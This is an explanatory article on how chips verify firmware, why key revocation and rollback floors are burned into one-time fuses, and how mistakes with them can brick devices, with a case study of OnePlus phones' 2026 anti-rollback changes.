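# Bricking hardware fleets through malicious or mistaken key revocation

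## How a chip decides which firmware it may run

Firmware is software that gives low-level control over a device's hardware (*How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*, a 2018 notice from NIST, the US standards agency). It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and it runs before the operating system, so whoever controls the firmware can control everything that starts after it. Many phones, PCs and AI accelerators therefore check an image (a complete packaged copy of the firmware) before running it, and refuse to run it if the maker has not approved it.

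Makers sometimes have to withdraw that approval. They can revoke a key, marking it as no longer accepted, or raise the lowest firmware version a device will run. On many chips, neither change can be undone. If the maker gets one wrong, or an attacker makes one, the device may refuse every image anyone can supply. It is then bricked, and the owner has to replace the hardware. Makers usually give every device in a fleet the same keys and updates, so one mistake can affect the whole fleet.

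### Keys, hashes and fuses

A chip checks firmware using public-key cryptography. The maker generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. To sign a firmware image, the maker computes the image's hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length that changes if even one bit of the image changes. It then combines the hash with the private key, also called the signing key, to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the image and was made with the private key, but cannot in practice work out the private key.

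One practical advantage is that the signing key never has to be on the production line. A company can have its devices built in factories that are not secure, as NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, the manual for its DRIVE AGX Xavier car computer, points out. Many makers keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that generates keys and signs with them without releasing them. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide to its Jetson modules for robots and other embedded machines, recommends generating keys with a hardware security module.

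A chip must verify a public key before using it to check firmware. Otherwise, an attacker could generate a new key pair, sign a malicious image and store both the image and the new public key on the device. Fuses provide a fixed reference for verifying the key. A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit that starts at 0 and that a voltage can permanently change to 1. A number stored across several fuses can still change, but only by turning more 0s into 1s. In NVIDIA's example, a value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but never 4, because 4 (binary 100) would require the lowest bit to return to 0.

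Fuses are scarce, so makers generally burn a hash of the public key into them and keep the key itself in ordinary storage. On the Xavier, the public key is 3,072 bits and the hash is 256 bits.

### One start-up, step by step

The Xavier is an older chip, but it is a good example because NVIDIA documents each stage of its boot sequence. The chip first runs the boot ROM, code that is built into the silicon and that nobody can alter after manufacture.

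1. Power comes on and the boot ROM runs. It reads a small configuration table from ordinary storage. The table carries a public key and a signature.
2. The boot ROM computes the hash of that public key and compares it with the hash in the fuses. A mismatch means that this is not the key the manufacturer chose.
3. If the hashes match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the table. When either check fails, it tries again with the spare copies of the table, of which there can be 63.
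4. The boot ROM reads the boot loader, the next piece of firmware, and checks its signature with the same key. The signature covers a header that contains the loader's hash, so altering the loader breaks the check too. Here the boot ROM can try three spare copies.
5. The boot ROM copies the boot loader into working memory, locks down the security features and hands over control.
6. The boot loader write-protects the storage that holds it and the operating system, and passes control to the validated operating system.

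When every copy fails, the boot ROM enters a recovery mode and waits for instructions over USB. If the manufacturer has secured recovery mode, the boot ROM compares the key in each incoming message with the same fused hash and then verifies the signature, so a technician still needs messages signed with an accepted key.

Engineers call the boot ROM and its fuses the root of trust, since nothing earlier exists to check them, and the sequence that follows a chain of trust, since each stage verifies the next. Because the root is immutable, no update can remove a flaw in it. Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, reported a USB flaw of this kind in the boot ROM of two generations of Apple chips. On Jetson modules, the fuses secure the chain only as far as the boot loader, which then checks whatever it loads with a separate set of keys.

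NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which run much of the world's AI, follow the same pattern with different parts. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the process for the Hopper and Blackwell generations. A dedicated security processor inside the GPU starts from its own ROM when the power comes on, independently of the host computer. The host's driver then sends it the location of the next firmware stage, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor verifies and starts that stage, which then verifies and loads the firmware that manages the GPU.

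Chips differ in whose signature they require on firmware. The company that builds a product around a Xavier burns the hash of its own key into the chip and signs its own boot loader. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Hopper and Blackwell GPUs run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware from the moment it loads until the next reset. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open design for the root of trust in data-centre chips, uses firmware signed by both the chip's vendor and its owner. The owner can have a hash of its own key burned into fuses, after which the boot ROM rejects any image that lacks the owner's signature.

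Firmware with a genuine signature can still be faulty, and an update can fail halfway, so many devices have two firmware slots. NVIDIA's *Jetson Xavier NX / AGX Xavier / TX2 Update and Redundancy* describes a scheme in which the device runs from one slot while the other may hold an older, identical or newer version of the system. If the current slot fails repeatedly during or just after start-up, the device can switch to the other. An update can go into the idle slot first, which leaves the previous image as a fallback, but this only helps while the chip still accepts that image.

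### Why a valid signature is not enough

A signature shows who approved a firmware image and that nobody has altered it since. It stays valid even if someone later finds a mistake in the image. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, explains that the start-up check shows that firmware is authentic, but not that it is free of vulnerabilities or that the maker still approves of it.

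This makes a rollback attack possible. Suppose that version 5 of the firmware has a security hole and version 6 closes it. An attacker who can write to the device's storage replaces version 6 with version 5. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so the boot ROM starts it, and the attacker then uses the old hole. Publishing the fix has not protected this device, and may have made it less safe by showing attackers where to look. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a short note on the company's countermeasure, gives the same reason for blocking obsolete software, which is that it once held valid credentials and so will pass the signature check alone. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that the secure mode of NVIDIA's GPUs has to withstand.

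Old firmware images can stay dangerous for years. The best recent evidence comes from Secure Boot on PCs, which applies a similar signature check to the software that starts the operating system. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 Microsoft-signed boot loaders that attackers could still use to bypass the check through decade-old vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) describes real attacks in which intruders gained administrator access to diplomatic networks in Central Asia and then exploited signed boot files that nobody had revoked. The Windows machines were patched but had not received the instruction to stop accepting the old files.

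A maker also cannot avoid the problem by signing only sound firmware, because it may not learn of a flaw until long afterwards. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that AI models at the two companies had independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the standard firmware of PCs. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, makers will probably learn more often that firmware they signed years ago is unsafe, and so want to withdraw approval more often.

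The other reason for withdrawing trust is that signing keys leak. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, collected cases for the firmware-security company Binarly, several of them involving Boot Guard, Intel's check on the earliest firmware a PC runs:

- In October 2022 a user of the code-sharing site GitHub published 6 gigabytes of firmware material that included five private Boot Guard keys and one other private key. The leak affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.
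- In April 2023 a ransomware gang stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the PC maker MSI. The haul included four Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products.
- In 2025 two private keys turned up inside a firmware update package for laptops made by Clevo. Binarly found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte machines that relied on them.

Clevo had published the package itself, so no break-in was needed to obtain the keys. In October 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, explained that anyone able to write to an affected machine's flash storage could sign malicious firmware with the leaked keys, and the machine would trust it from the earliest stage of start-up.

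Matrosov and Pagani also found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025, even excluding the Clevo leak. They attribute this to the reference hash being stored in fuses, which the manufacturer cannot easily update once set. These chips have a permanent record of which key to trust and no workable way to revoke that trust. A leak can be expensive even when the key does not sign firmware. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reported that Keystone, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, would destroy the devices after hackers stole the key that proves its devices genuine.

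A security hole in old firmware and a leaked signing key need different remedies. To block an old image with a hole, the maker can number its releases and have the chip refuse any below a set minimum. This doesn't stop someone who has stolen the signing key, because they can put any number on a malicious image. The maker then has to revoke the key and sign with another, which works only if the chip already has a way to recognise the replacement. Revoking the key would also block the old image, but it would block every good image signed with that key too.

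A gentler option is to let the chip start and have someone else check its firmware. The H100 can produce a signed report of the firmware it is running, and Gu and colleagues describe how a customer's software can inspect that report before sending the GPU any data. This protects customers who check, but it does not stop the chip from running the old image.

### Why the withdrawal goes into fuses

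To enforce a revocation, a chip needs at least one piece of information that an attacker cannot return to an earlier state. If the chip keeps its list of revoked keys, or its lowest acceptable version, in the same flash memory as the firmware, an attacker who can replace the firmware can usually change that entry too. Signing the list does not solve the problem, because the attacker can restore a copy from before the revocation, whose signature is still valid. This is the same rollback attack, aimed at the list instead of the firmware.

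Designers have to judge how much access an attacker might have, and those who design data-centre chips assume a lot. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker, on site or remote, may be able to write new firmware to the GPU. For the assets it values most, including the version record in the fuses, CHIPS Alliance goes further and assumes that the attacker controls all the changeable code on the chip. The boot ROM then cannot rely on anything that software can rewrite. It can rely on fuses because their physical state changes in only one direction. A version counter in fuses can only rise, and a chip built to the Caliptra design refuses any image whose version is below the counter, even if its signature is valid. Key revocation on the Jetson Orin is also final, so once it has taken effect, switching the setting back to zero does not restore the key.

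The permanent version record can be quite small. According to NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, the Orin does not have enough fuses to give each firmware component a separate counter. Instead, a signed table lists the minimum versions of most components, and the fuses record the minimum version of the table itself. Those components are checked against the table, and the table against the fuses, so an attacker who restores an old version of either fails a check.

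This scheme works because nobody, including the maker and the owner, can reverse a burned fuse. NVIDIA calls fuse burning "high-risk" for this reason. It urges manufacturers to do a trial run first and cautions that burning interdependent fuses in the wrong order could leave a device inoperable. CHIPS Alliance expects makers to use its rollback counters "sparingly". Care in the factory removes only part of the risk. Manufacturers can lock most fuses before a device ships, but the fuses that record revocations and minimum versions must stay writable in the field so that the maker can respond to a leaked key or a newly found vulnerability. A faulty update can therefore burn them, and so can an attacker who gains enough control of the software that writes them. Restoring the old firmware won't help afterwards, because the chip will now reject it.

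## Rollback floors, revoked keys and when a device is bricked

Whether a burned fuse disables a device depends on which firmware images the chip will still accept afterwards. The fuses hold two facts that decide this: the set of revoked signing keys, R, and the rollback floor, F, which is the lowest security version number the chip will accept. Each image carries its own security version number, v, and a signature made with some key, k. The image starts only if both of these conditions hold:

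- k is not in R
- v ≥ F

Suppose a chip recognises keys 1 and 2, has revoked key 1, and has a rollback floor of 7. It will start an image numbered 8 and signed with key 2, but not one numbered 6 and signed with the same key. It will reject any image signed with key 1, whatever its number. The ordinary signature check still applies, so the chip must also recognise the signing key, and the image must be unaltered.

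Unlike a release number, a security version number can stay the same until a release fixes a flaw that an attacker could exploit by reinstalling an older one. RS-Key's *Anti-rollback*, the documentation of an open-source security key built on the RP2350 microcontroller, illustrates this with four releases. Two fix security holes (a PIN bypass and a faulty signature check), and two only add features. Only the fixes give an owner a reason to raise the floor. Releases with the same number can replace one another freely, since the chip accepts an image whose number equals F.

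According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's boot ROM first checks the vendor's key against a row of revocation fuses, where a 1 in position n disables key n. It then verifies the image's signatures before comparing its version number with the floor. Comparing the version earlier would be worthless, because an attacker can write any number into an image whose signature nobody has verified yet.

### Why the set of acceptable images only shrinks

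Burning fuses can raise the floor from F to a higher value F′, or add keys to R to give a larger set R′. No burn can make the chip accept an image that it refused before. If an image passes the new test, its key is not in R′, so it is not in the smaller set R either. Its number is at least F′, so it is also at least F. The image would therefore have passed the old test too. According to CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification*, Caliptra's command for writing fuses in the field cannot reverse a burn, because it fails if the new data would turn any 1 back into a 0.

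This argument covers the fuses that store F and R, but a chip may have other fuses that loosen the test. Caliptra has one that turns off version checking, and CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* warns manufacturers never to burn it on production devices. An empty key slot is another gap, because anyone able to burn a new key's hash into it could enlarge the set. Espressif's *Secure Boot v2*, a guide to one of the company's microcontrollers, therefore tells manufacturers to revoke every unused slot before a device leaves the factory.

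The chip's test can only get stricter, but the maker can keep signing new images that pass it. A floor of 10 blocks every image numbered 9 or lower, including all those on the maker's servers, but it doesn't block new images numbered 10 or higher. The fuses alone therefore rarely determine whether a device is lost.

### When a device counts as bricked

A device is bricked when it cannot start and no working image exists, or will exist, that meets three conditions: the chip accepts it, someone has signed it or can and will sign it, and there is a way to get it onto the device. The image has to work because one that passes the chip's test can still crash. The owner of a bricked device has to replace the hardware.

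The clearest case of bricking is a chip whose trusted keys have all been revoked. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020), part of the developer guide for the company's Versal chips, describes three fuse slots for hashes of the primary public key. The manufacturer can revoke two of the three, but if it also revokes the last one, the device no longer boots because the chip has no key left to check any signature against.

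Espressif's chip can reach the same state without anyone deciding to revoke a key. With one optional setting, the boot ROM revokes a key as soon as signature verification with that key fails, though not when the signature block is malformed or the image hash doesn't match. Espressif offers the setting as a strong defence against physical attacks, but warns that it could permanently brick the device if failed checks revoke all its keys.

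A device can also run out of usable keys while some remain unrevoked. Each Caliptra image carries a conventional elliptic-curve signature and one designed to withstand quantum computers. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* describes 16 slots for vendor keys, and each can cover several keys of both types. The boot ROM treats a slot as functional only if it has at least one unrevoked key of each type, so a slot with four good elliptic-curve keys is useless once the maker has revoked all its quantum-resistant ones.

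A high rollback floor F can invalidate every image that exists today, so that the device depends on someone signing a new one. It cannot shut out every possible image, provided that image numbers can go as high as the floor can, because the chip always accepts a properly signed image numbered exactly F.

That person or company may be unable or unwilling to do it. The maker may have lost the private key, gone out of business or stopped supporting the product. On a Caliptra chip that requires both the vendor's and the owner's signatures, either party can block new firmware by withholding its signature. Spare keys help only if the manufacturer still has their private halves. Espressif advises manufacturers to sign applications with one private key at a time and to store the others securely elsewhere. A device that lacks a willing signer can still stop being bricked without any hardware change,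 for example if the maker finds a backup of the key or a buyer of the company resumes support.

Finally, an acceptable, signed image is no use if it cannot reach the chip. On Espressif's chip, for example, the boot ROM checks a boot loader, which checks the application. Over-the-air updates replace the application but not the boot loader. Suppose a manufacturer signed the boot loader with key 1 only, then sends out an application signed with key 2 that revokes key 1. At the next restart, the boot ROM rejects the boot loader, so the application never runs.

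The manufacturer still holds key 2 and can sign a new boot loader, but must now load it through a physical connection. Espressif calls permanently disabling the serial download mode the most secure option for production devices. On a device with that mode disabled, the manufacturer may have no way to install the new boot loader. To avoid this, Espressif recommends signing the boot loader in the factory with every key the device will need in its lifetime. In its procedure for changing keys, the new application also checks the boot loader against key 2 before revoking key 1.

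### Failures that only look like bricks

Many devices that do not start are not bricked, because the owner or a technician can still restore them with a setting, a newly signed image or a service tool. Bricked and recoverable devices can both show a blank screen. Whether a device can be recovered often depends on what the maker built in beforehand.

Espressif (2026) describes an option on some of its newer chips in which the boot ROM tries a separate recovery boot loader when the main one fails. When the RP2350 refuses an image, it enters a mode in which the owner can load another over USB. In a start-up sequence that CHIPS Alliance added to the Caliptra specification in July 2025, the server's management controller or a similar component on the circuit board sends the image directly to the boot ROM, so the chip can start even if the usual copy in storage is damaged. The boot ROM applies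 the same acceptance test to an image that arrives this way, so it still refuses one signed with a revoked key or a version below the rollback floor.

Android's standard design also allows the floor to be lowered. The Android Open Source Project uses the same rule, that an image's number must equal or exceed the stored one, but it requires only that the device can detect tampering with the stored number, so the number can still be changed. Unlocking the phone, which requires physical presence, erases the user's data and resets the stored numbers to zero. If the floor is too high, the user can therefore recover the phone but loses the data on it. If the phone's maker also keeps a floor in fuses, unlocking cannot lower that one.

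The same fault can brick one chip but not another of the same design. A Caliptra chip can keep a record of its current owner in ordinary storage and authenticate it with a secret key. In some configurations, the chip derives this key partly from random data in its fuses. Burning new random data changes the key, and the chip can then no longer verify who owns it unless it authenticates the record again. CHIPS Alliance warns that this may "brick" the device or require a recovery procedure. An emergency override exists for when there is no backup of the record, but it requires a vendor recovery key, and the manufacturer may not have burned that key's hash into the chip.

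### How fuses count, and where the count ends

Since a burned fuse cannot return to 0, fuses cannot hold an ordinary binary counter. Makers use one-hot encoding instead, in which n burned bits in a row stand for the value n. In a field of four fuses, the floors 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 look like this:

0000, 0001, 0011, 0111, 1111

Each step burns one more bit. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* gives the stored pattern for n as 2ⁿ − 1. Microchip, another chip maker, calls the scheme a thermometer counter, since the burned bits fill from one end. One of its chips uses 255 fuses to count to 255, a range that ordinary binary would cover with 8 bits.

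The encoding is wasteful but safe against power cuts. If the power fails partway through a burn, only some of the new bits are set, so the floor ends up between the old value and the new one. The floor cannot fall, and the boot ROM burns the remaining bits at the next start.

Errors from worn or defective fuses are harder to correct. Memory designers usually add check bits that let a chip detect and correct an error, but these have to change whenever the data changes, and a fuse cannot return to 0 once it is set to 1. CHIPS Alliance therefore recommends storing each bit of the floor in three fuses and reading it as 1 if any of the three is 1. It prefers this to a majority vote because a fuse is far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 on its own.

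A one-hot field can't count any higher once its last bit is burned, so a 32-bit field stops at 32, or at 10 if the designer stores every bit three times within the same 32 fuses. A maker that raised the floor four times a year would use up the 32-step field in eight years and the 10-step one in two and a half. CHIPS Alliance requires the counters for Caliptra's main firmware to reach at least 64.

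A device still works after its rollback floor reaches the maximum. The chip keeps enforcing that value, and the maker can keep issuing firmware as long as every image carries it. But the maker can no longer raise the floor to block one of these images when a later one replaces it. The RP2350 has 48 steps. Once they are used up, RS-Key recommends signing the fixed firmware with a new key, confirming that it boots, and then revoking the old key, which blocks all the old images. The chip has only four key slots, so this works about three times, and only if the owner kept slots free. RS-Key's current locking procedure, however, revokes the three unused ones. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* explains that a chip with a fixed store of keys can use only those that the manufacturer put there in advance.

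An owner can also make the steps last longer by raising the floor less often. Each one-step increase shuts out every build the owner numbered below the new floor, however many there are. RS-Key points out that skipping several increases and then raising the floor once gives the same eventual protection as raising it every time, and burns fewer fuses. However, the old security holes stay open in the meantime.

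Silicon Labs' *SE Anti-Rollback OTP Bit Consumption* describes microcontrollers that use up one-time-programmable bits during many routine security operations, including three bits for each firmware upgrade. When the bits run out, the device enters an "End of Life" state and can take no more firmware updates. This should be rare, because the minimum supply of about 16,000 bits would last for more than 5,000 upgrades. A device in this state is not bricked while its current firmware works, but it will be if it later needs new firmware to start.

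### A release's own number and the floor it requests

Some chips raise the floor automatically. When an RP2350 starts an image numbered above its floor, it immediately burns the floor up to that number. Caliptra does the same for its core firmware. On these chips, the maker can keep an older image available only by giving the new one the same number.

For other firmware components on the chip, CHIPS Alliance offers makers an optional scheme with two numbers. One is the image's security version, which the chip compares with the floor. The other specifies the minimum version to burn into the chip's fuses. For example, release 10 can specify a floor of 7. A device that installs it runs version 10 but would still accept 7, 8 or 9. The maker can raise the floor to 10 in a later release, after seeing how version 10 behaves across the fleet.

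A release may not request a floor above its own number. If it does, the chip rejects the request before burning anything, so a release cannot lock itself out. When the chip accepts a request from release v for floor m, the new floor is the higher of m and the existing floor F. The image could start only because v ≥ F, and the restriction guarantees that v ≥ m, so the chip will accept the same image next time.

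The restriction catches a slip such as setting a floor of 30 in release 10, but not one such as entering 30 for both numbers. The chip would then burn its floor up to 30, leaving two steps in a 32-bit field. The fleet would still be usable, because the maker can number its next release 30 or higher, but one update would have used up 20 years' worth of annual increases.

Both numbers must also fit within the fuse field. In the specification's sample configuration, each component's field has 8 usable steps, so a chip built that way would reject a release numbered 10.

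Makers can save fuses by letting several components share one floor, but raising it for one component then also blocks old versions of the others. A chip's new owner inherits whatever floor the previous owner's firmware burned and cannot reset it.

### What happens when release 10 is faulty

Suppose a fleet of devices uses the scheme with two numbers. Their floor is 7, they are running release 9, and their fuse fields are large enough. The maker discovers a security hole in release 9 and sends every device release 10, which fixes the hole but has a bug that makes the devices crash under load. The maker's options then depend on the floor that release 10 requested.

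| Security version of the image | If release 10 requested floor 7 | If release 10 requested floor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or lower | Refused | Refused |
| 7, 8 or 9 | Starts | Refused permanently |
| 10, the faulty release | Starts, then crashes | Starts, then crashes |
| A corrected release numbered 10 or higher | Starts | Starts |

If release 10 specified a rollback floor of 7, the boot ROM burned no fuses. The operators can reinstall release 9 the same day and accept the security hole until a corrected version is ready.

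If it requested 10, the boot ROM burned three more fuses on each device. Those devices can never run release 9 again, even if a second firmware slot still holds an intact copy. The only remedy is a new signed release numbered 10 or higher. The maker can correct the bug and reuse the number 10, because the chip accepts an image whose number equals the floor.

The devices are not yet bricked, because a corrected release would pass the chip's test and the maker is presumably willing to sign one. Getting it onto the devices may be harder. Normally the running firmware receives, checks and installs updates. If release 10 runs for an hour before it crashes, that may be long enough to install the fix. If it crashes during start-up, the new image needs a recovery route that does not rely on the faulty firmware. A device with no such route is bricked, and so is the whole fleet if the maker has closed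 down or lost its key.

This mistake is easy to make because of the timing of the burn. In Caliptra, the boot ROM burns the new floor after verifying the release but before the release runs. CHIPS Alliance chose this order so that an attacker who takes over the running firmware cannot set the floor to a value of their choice. But this order also commits a device to release 10 before anyone has seen that release work on it. Makers who use the two-number scheme can avoid this by requesting a low floor at first.

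Revoking a key in Caliptra follows the opposite order. Under the procedure in the CHIPS Alliance guide, part of which is still in development, the device first starts firmware signed with the new key, and that firmware then burns the fuse that revokes the old key. If the new key is in a different slot, the operator can switch to it by changing a hardware setting, without burning any fuses, and can switch back if the new firmware has a fatal fault.

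Other designers also wait before raising the floor. Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* describes a chip that raises the floor only after a new application has passed its own tests and marked itself valid. Until then, the old version stays available to both the owner and an attacker. The Android Open Source Project recommends a similar delay but suggests having the boot loader raise the floor at the first restart after the new system has been shown to work. The main operating system then doesn't need the power to raise it.

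## Phones disabled by rollback floors

In January 2026, it emerged that the phone maker OnePlus had raised the rollback floor on several of its models from 0 to 1. Owners who later installed older software or a custom system (a version of Android not made by the phone's maker) risked ending up with a phone that would not start and that the usual repair tools could not revive. OnePlus then said it had only paused downgrades temporarily, which is hard to reconcile with raising a floor stored in a fuse that nobody can reset.

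### Which updates raised the floor

OnePlus, owned by the Chinese company Oppo, ships its phones with ColorOS in China and OxygenOS elsewhere, two versions of Android that share much of their code. A member of XDA, a forum for people who modify their phones, first warned that new ColorOS builds burned a fuse. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!*, a guide also for hobbyists, collected the details, and Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) brought them to a wider audience on 19 January.

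DroidWin's *How to Check Anti RollBack Index of OnePlus Device & Firmware* later listed the security version numbers that an automated check found in the firmware files. The results, dated 2 February, only partly match the January reports.

| Model | Build | January reports | Number found in the firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 13 | 16.0.3.501 | Raises the floor in ColorOS | 1 in China, India, Europe and the global version |
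| OnePlus 13T | 16.0.3.501 | Raises the floor in ColorOS | Not listed |
| OnePlus Ace 5 and Ace 5 Pro | 16.0.3.500 | Raises the floor in ColorOS | Not listed |
| OnePlus 15 | 16.0.3.503 | Raises the floor in ColorOS | 0 |
| OnePlus 12 | 16.0.3.500 | Not yet affected | 1 in China, India, Europe and the global version |

The higher number had spread further than the first reports suggested, reaching the OnePlus 12 and the OxygenOS builds used outside China. The press repeatedly named the OnePlus 15, but its build carried a 0. The reports may have been wrong about that model, or the check may have missed something. *What ARB 1 means*, a safety notice on the phone firmware archive danielspringer.at, cautions that a tool of this kind may not detect every maker's version of rollback protection.

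### Why older software stopped the phones

The rollback number belongs to the boot loader files and doesn't depend on the Android version. According to danielspringer.at, installing boot loader files numbered 1 raises a phone's floor from 0 to 1, and installing files numbered 0 afterward disables the phone. Custom operating systems were a risk because their packages can include boot loader files, and almost all of those then available for the OnePlus 13 dated from before the change, according to DroidWin.

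The official update burns the fuse, and the phone keeps working normally. If the owner installs an older boot loader weeks or months later, the chip rejects it because its number is below the floor. Some accounts, including 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software*, mistakenly describe the older software as tripping the fuse.

The phone could prevent this by comparing the two numbers before it overwrites anything. Android Authority's *I've been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a design in which the owner would only see an installation error. If a tool writes the old files first and the chip checks them only at the next start, the working boot loader may already be gone.

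Hobbyists used to repair such phones through emergency download mode, in which a phone that cannot start normally waits for instructions over USB. A program on the owner's computer sends the phone a small loader, which writes fresh firmware to the phone's storage. According to the XDA warning, which 9to5Google reproduced, the existing unofficial tools and loaders would all fail on a phone with the burned fuse.

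The fuse is not broken. It stores a number, and the chip should still start any properly signed boot loader that meets it. DroidWin's explanation that software cannot mend broken hardware is therefore misleading. The tools more likely failed because the loaders and firmware they supplied still carried a 0. DroidWin's own advice supports this, since it says a phone that has failed for some other reason can still be repaired in emergency download mode with files from the 16.0.3.500 series or later. Those files were very hard to find, but they should also rescue a phone disabled by old software, because the chip applies the same test in both cases.

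The only remaining option was the company's own service centres. Most reports said the phones needed a new motherboard, although Android Authority's opinion writer conceded that an authorised service centre might be able to fix them without one. The writer also noted that OnePlus's official repair tools now require a login, often one that belongs to a service centre. Some of these phones may therefore have been recoverable failures in the strict sense, where an acceptable image and a way to install it exist but the owner has access to neither. This makes little practical difference to someone whose nearest service centre refuses the repair.

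It is unclear how many phones were lost. Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback* mentions one OnePlus 13 owner, described in the XDA thread, who had to get a new motherboard, but it is unclear whether the right files could have saved the old one. The number of news articles does not indicate how many phones were affected, because most of them rely on the same XDA thread and on DroidWin. The articles agree that the risk was to the minority of users who went back to an older version or replaced the system, and that someone who only installed official updates would have noticed nothing.

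### How a temporary pause fits a permanent fuse

OnePlus responded on 27 January, telling Android Authority that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update (*Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it*, 2026). Until then, customers who wanted an older version could contact its after-sales service. It confirmed that this applied to OxygenOS as well as ColorOS. It did not say what the security problem was or who would pay for repairs. It also referred to builds numbered 16.0.2.50x, whereas the hobbyists had identified 16.0.3.50x, and nobody has explained the difference.

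The press took the statement as good news. Sattelberg, in *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon*, expected owners to wait a month or two. Mohammed, in *OnePlus Confirms Anti-Rollback Bricking Issue Is Temporary*, wrote that the next update would make custom systems possible again. DroidWin was more sceptical and asked why a genuine security measure would be temporary.

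The promise makes sense if OnePlus meant the downgrades and not the floor. The chip checks the number, not the age of the software, so OnePlus could package an older release of Android with boot loader files numbered 1, sign the result and offer it for download. A phone with a floor of 1 would accept it. The phone would permanently reject the old download, numbered 0, including any copy the owner had saved. This also answers DroidWin's question, at least if the security hole was in the boot loader, because the owner could go back to Android 15 while the flawed boot loader stayed locked out.

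OnePlus seems to have at least partly restored downgrades. It withdrew its official downgrade packages for the OnePlus 12 and 13 in January, but according to an undated update to DroidWin's guide, it began releasing packages again, a few at a time, for going from OxygenOS 16 to an older build. DroidWin also added an Android 15 build, 15.0.0.862, to its list of updates that owners of the OnePlus 12, 13 and Ace 5 should avoid if they wanted to keep their floor at 0. If that build does have a floor value of 1, OnePlus had already produced older software that a phone with a raised floor can run.

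There is less evidence that the packages work on such phones. DroidWin's *Downgrade OnePlus from Android 16 to 15/OxygenOS 16 to 15* lists official packages for eight models but warns that even these might disable a phone. One reader with a OnePlus 13 commented that the installation failed as soon as they selected the file. It isn't clear whether that phone's floor had risen, but if it had, the official installer checked before writing anything.

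OnePlus did not lower the floor itself. In *Oneplus 13 OP13 Anti Rollback Level (ARB=1)?*, a discussion on the forum of the custom system /e/OS, the owner of a European OnePlus 13 recorded the phone's anti-rollback level through a series of updates. Build 16.0.0.210 was the last at level 0, and build 16.0.5.703, which included the April 2026 security fixes, was at level 1. OnePlus could hardly have gone back, because a level 0 update would have failed the test on every phone already at level 1.

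Custom systems recovered in the same way. The owner of the European phone checked that the boot loader files in /e/OS 3.7.1 also carried a 1, installed it on the phone with the raised floor, and reported that it started normally. In the thread *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, on the forum of another custom system, iodéOS, an adviser told an owner in the same position that the current iodéOS build was safe because the numbers matched. The adviser also told the owner not to install any newer OxygenOS first, which is sensible because a later update could raise the floor again. *OnePlus ARB Checker* (Bartixxx, 2026) offers an app that warns owners before they install an update that raises the floor.

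### The updates that OnePlus paused in May

On 15 May 2026, OnePlus stopped the rollout of two series of OxygenOS updates, 16.0.5 and 16.0.7. PhoneArena's *Latest OxygenOS updates turn OnePlus phones into bricks* quoted the company's first explanation, that "a small number of devices" had trouble restarting and booting after the update. PhoneArena added that some owners' phones restarted in an endless loop.

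Three days later OnePlus resumed the rollout and gave a different account. Schoon's *OnePlus resumes rollout of latest OxygenOS update following boot issues* reported that the company now attributed the problem to a build it had never sent to customers and said there had been "no external user impact". Android Authority's *OnePlus ends update pause, says you can use your device with confidence* (2026) carried the same explanation. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the devices in the first were OnePlus's own test phones, which would leave PhoneArena's report of affected owners unexplained.

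The rollback floor was probably not the cause. The reported failures followed an upgrade, and the floor blocks only older files. The forum users also checked a OnePlus 13 build from each of the two series and found the number 1 in both, the same as in January, so those builds would not have burned another fuse on a phone that already had the January update. A phone that keeps restarting may well have passed the boot loader check and crashed afterwards. None of the coverage connects the failures with rollback protection.

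The floor could still have made a faulty update worse for some people. DroidWin's instructions for reading the number show that these phones hold two copies of the boot loader's configuration, one for each firmware slot. When a phone goes directly from build 16.0.0.210 to build 16.0.5.703, as the European owner's did, its floor rises to 1, but the idle slot may still contain the old boot loader, whose number is 0. If the new system then fails and the phone falls back to that old boot loader, the chip will refuse to run it. This could disable the phone of someone who had never tried to downgrade. No report shows that this happened in May.

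### Earlier cases at other phone makers

Other companies had used rollback floors on phones for years before OnePlus did. Android Authority's January report names Google and Xiaomi, including its Redmi and Poco brands.

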